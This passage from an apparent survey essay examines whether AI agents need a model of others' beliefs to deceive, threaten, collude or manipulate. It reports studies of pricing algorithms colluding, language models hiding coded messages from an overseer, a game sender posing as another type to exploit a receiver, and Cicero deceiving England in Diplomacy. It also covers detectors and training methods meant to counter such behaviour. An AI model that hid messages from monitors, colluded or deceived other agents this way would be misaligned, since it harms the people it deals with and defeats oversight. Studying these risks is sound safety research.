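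Something like this may have happened in Germany, where petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017. The algorithms used data such as past prices, information about competitors and the weather. Hammond and colleagues cite a finding that margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, which they read as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude. They add that it is hard to say that systems this simple intended to collude.

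Secret communication is more likely to require a model of beliefs. In a study that Hammond and colleagues describe, one language model had to hide a message in ordinary text so that another model could read it but an equally capable overseer would not notice it. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time. Success rates rose significantly when the two models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. A sender could find a working code by chance, but to devise one for a new partner and a new overseer, it would have to keep track of what each of them knows.

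### Manipulation

An agent can also steer another's later choices to its own advantage. Alon and colleagues study this in a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender offers a receiver some share of one unit of money. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way, and if it rejects, neither gets anything. The simplest self-interested sender has no model of the receiver. After a rejection it considers only higher offers, and after an acceptance it never offers more than that amount again. A planner that knows this rule can work out that it should reject the early, low offers, without needing a model of the sender's beliefs.

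The table compares the two ways of planning for each harm. A fixed-option planner could also do what the last column describes if it had seen the same trick work in a similar situation, just as a chimpanzee could follow a rule about behaviour.

| Harm | What a fixed-option planner's tree must contain | What requires a model of beliefs in a new situation |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | A hidden fact, a visible move and predicted responses to it | Fitting the lie to what this listener already thinks |
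| Threats | A move that binds the planner, and the target's payoffs | Making an empty threat convincing |
| Collusion | Repeated rounds and a competitor that responds to earlier moves | Writing messages that a partner will understand and an overseer will miss |
| Manipulation | A rule that links the other agent's later choices to the planner's moves | Posing as a different type of agent |

In the war game, the extortion example and the petrol example, the worst-case planner did nothing harmful. Each of these harms benefits the planner only if the other agent responds favourably, which a worst-case planner never assumes. But it isn't safe in general, because it can still do damage that doesn't depend on anyone's response, such as using up a shared resource. It also misses the benefits of cooperation, as in the stag hunt.

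### How a deeper model exploits a shallower one

Alon and colleagues show what an agent can achieve by posing as another type. Their receiver doesn't know whether the sender makes offers at random or is self-interested, with a low or a high minimum that it wants to keep. The receiver updates its probabilities for these types with Bayes' rule. If it thinks the sender is self-interested, it rejects low offers to push them up. If it thinks the offers are random, it accepts any offer, because rejecting them achieves nothing.

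A more sophisticated sender simulates this receiver, including how its beliefs change. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a simple self-interested sender would almost never make, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is as likely to make a low offer as a high one, so the receiver sees nothing wrong and keeps accepting them. On average, the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on the sender's minimum.

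The receiver can't solve this by reasoning longer, because an agent in an interactive POMDP can represent only agents at lower levels than its own. A receiver at a higher level would recognize what this sender is doing, but a sender one level above that receiver could still manipulate it in the same way.

Alon and colleagues therefore give the receiver a way to notice that something is wrong without knowing what. After every offer, it runs two checks on each type of sender that it knows:

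- *Typical behaviour.* It simulates 200 sequences of offers from that type and measures how much a standard file-compression program shrinks each one. A real sequence that shrinks much more or less than these is suspicious. A long run of identical low offers, for example, compresses far better than random ones would.
- *Expected reward.* It compares its total earnings with what it would probably have earned from that type.

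If a type fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. Once it has ruled out every type, it can infer only that the sender is outside its model, and it rejects all further offers. This hurts both players, but the sophisticated sender can predict it by simulating the receiver. To avoid triggering the detector, the sender has to vary its offers and let the receiver earn a believable amount, which narrows the gap between their earnings.

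The detector's settings involve a trade-off. When Alon and colleagues made it strict, it also flagged genuinely random senders, and the receiver lost money by refusing their offers. The strict detector made the sender with the high minimum give up on the game, while the sender with the low minimum kept up its disguise within the new limits for as long as this was profitable. Some settings cut the receiver's earnings by more than half.

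In zero-sum games, a receiver that has ruled out every type switches to minimax. A planner that plays for its security level does not act on beliefs about its opponent, so a deeper reasoner has none to exploit. The planner can still lose through errors in its evaluation function, as KataGo did.

Alon and colleagues conclude that theory of mind is necessary for deception. This conclusion follows largely from their definition of deception, which requires the deceiver to reason more deeply than its victim. Under the behavioural definition, the planner with the table in the war game is a counterexample.

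### Where the risks fall

Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when people don't want them to. They add seven risk factors: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security.

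Many of the risks in this scheme don't require belief modelling, which is not a separate category. In the "flash crash" of 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. High-frequency trading algorithms contributed by exploiting temporary imbalances, which requires reacting quickly to prices but not modelling anyone's beliefs. Even deception, which comes under information asymmetries, can result from ordinary profit-seeking. Hammond and colleagues describe a trading program, trained to maximise profit, that learned to manipulate a financial benchmark and so misled others about the market.

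Some failures happen because agents know too little about each other. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving conventions, where drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, where they pull over to the left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. A driver that predicted which way the other would go could have avoided many of these failures. Hammond and colleagues therefore present modelling other agents as a remedy for miscoordination. They note that it is less necessary in two-player zero-sum games, where equilibrium play guarantees a minimum expected payoff against any opponent.

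*A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) lists harms that theory of mind could make worse. For users, these are invasions of privacy, more targeted deception, and misplaced trust in systems that seem to understand them. Among AI agents, they are exploitation, escalating conflict, and collusion. The evidence for the multi-agent risks mostly shows that language models can do these things, not that theory of mind is responsible. In simulated war games, for instance, many models escalated unpredictably, sometimes as far as nuclear strikes, but this could just as well be a sign of poor judgement about the other side.

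### Does the analyst need to know?

One argument for ignoring the distinction is that a victim loses as much to a planner with a table as to one that understands minds. Park and colleagues take this view, saying that settling the definition is little comfort if a system's behaviour spreads false beliefs. Some safeguards also work without drawing the distinction. For example, Alon and colleagues' detector responds to a pattern of offers without identifying the reasoning behind it.

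Sahbane and colleagues tested two ways to train an honest signaller without inspecting its internals. One method removes the link between the signaller's move and the opponent's reply during training, so the signaller gains nothing by influencing the opponent. In the war game, it learned to retreat when weak. In a second game, the opponent has to guess a number that only the signaller can see. The signaller scores when the guess is right, but one time in ten it would score more from a particular wrong guess. It learned nothing useful in this game, because it can earn points only by influencing the guess, and the method rules out even honest influence. The other method, shielding, tests each improved strategy in every possible situation and rejects it if it meets the behavioural definition of deception. Shielding produced the best honest strategy in both games.

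The case for ignoring the distinction is weaker when analysts can't test every situation. Shielding worked because the games were small enough to test them all, and Sahbane and colleagues warn that this could become impractical in larger games. Analysts would then have to guess how the system will behave in untested situations, and the guess depends on how the system plans. A planner with a table will probably repeat tricks that have worked in familiar conditions, while one that models beliefs may produce a new trick the first time it meets someone with a false belief it can exploit.

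The remedies also differ. For a fixed-option planner, removing a move from the tree removes every plan that depends on it, so an analyst can rule out extortion by removing the planner's ability to commit. For a planner that models beliefs, an empty threat may work nearly as well as a real commitment, so giving the target a way to check the planner's claims may help more than removing that ability.

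The distinction therefore matters a good deal for predicting where a system will cause harm next, though little for deciding whether it has already caused harm. Finding that a system models other agents' beliefs isn't always a cause for concern, since a partner needs such a model to correct a misunderstanding.

### Language-model agents

Language-model agents don't fit either description well. Their options are not fixed in any useful sense, because a model that can write any message can also write any lie, threat or coded signal. An analyst can't list its moves and confirm that the harmful ones are missing. The analyst also can't assume that these agents will behave as well as worst-case planners, because an ordinary language model has no component that calculates a security level, and most of the interactions people want to use it for are not zero-sum.

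There is some evidence that language models represent beliefs. Nguyen describes studies from 2024 in which probes read other people's beliefs from a model's internal numbers, and changing those numbers significantly affected its answers to questions about false beliefs. The studies of chess networks had not run a similar experiment. However, in tests from 2023 and 2024, models that did well on standard false-belief tasks often failed when researchers made small changes to the wording or the situation. Those models are now old, but GPT-5.4 was also poor at working out its opponent's beliefs in the hide-and-seek experiments. Evidently, a model can represent beliefs without reliably using them to choose actions.

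Cicero, the Diplomacy program that paired planning with a language model, is an intermediate case. Meta trained it to send messages that matched the moves it expected to make. Park and colleagues found a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, promised England support if anyone invaded the North Sea, and then told Germany that England had been fooled. Cicero made the plan with Germany first, so a later change of mind doesn't explain the promise. But we can't tell from the transcript whether Cicero represented England's false belief or just produced the kind of message that usually precedes such an attack in human games.

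Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't settle this either. Chen and colleagues consider it uncertain whether such reasoning reflects the model's real intentions, though some researchers treat it as a record of the model's beliefs and intentions.

These harms don't depend on a model of beliefs, and that is also true for language models. A language-model agent that sets prices could learn to collude in the same way as a simple pricing algorithm, so a failed theory-of-mind test is no reason to trust it. Behavioural safeguards also work for language models in principle, but they are harder to apply. Alon and colleagues' receiver had a short list of sender types, each of which it could simulate, but nobody has such a list for everything a language model might say. Testers have to rely on sample conversations, which should include some where the other party holds an unusual false belief that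 the model could exploit. These could reveal a system that models beliefs, because one that has only learned common tricks would probably miss the opportunity.
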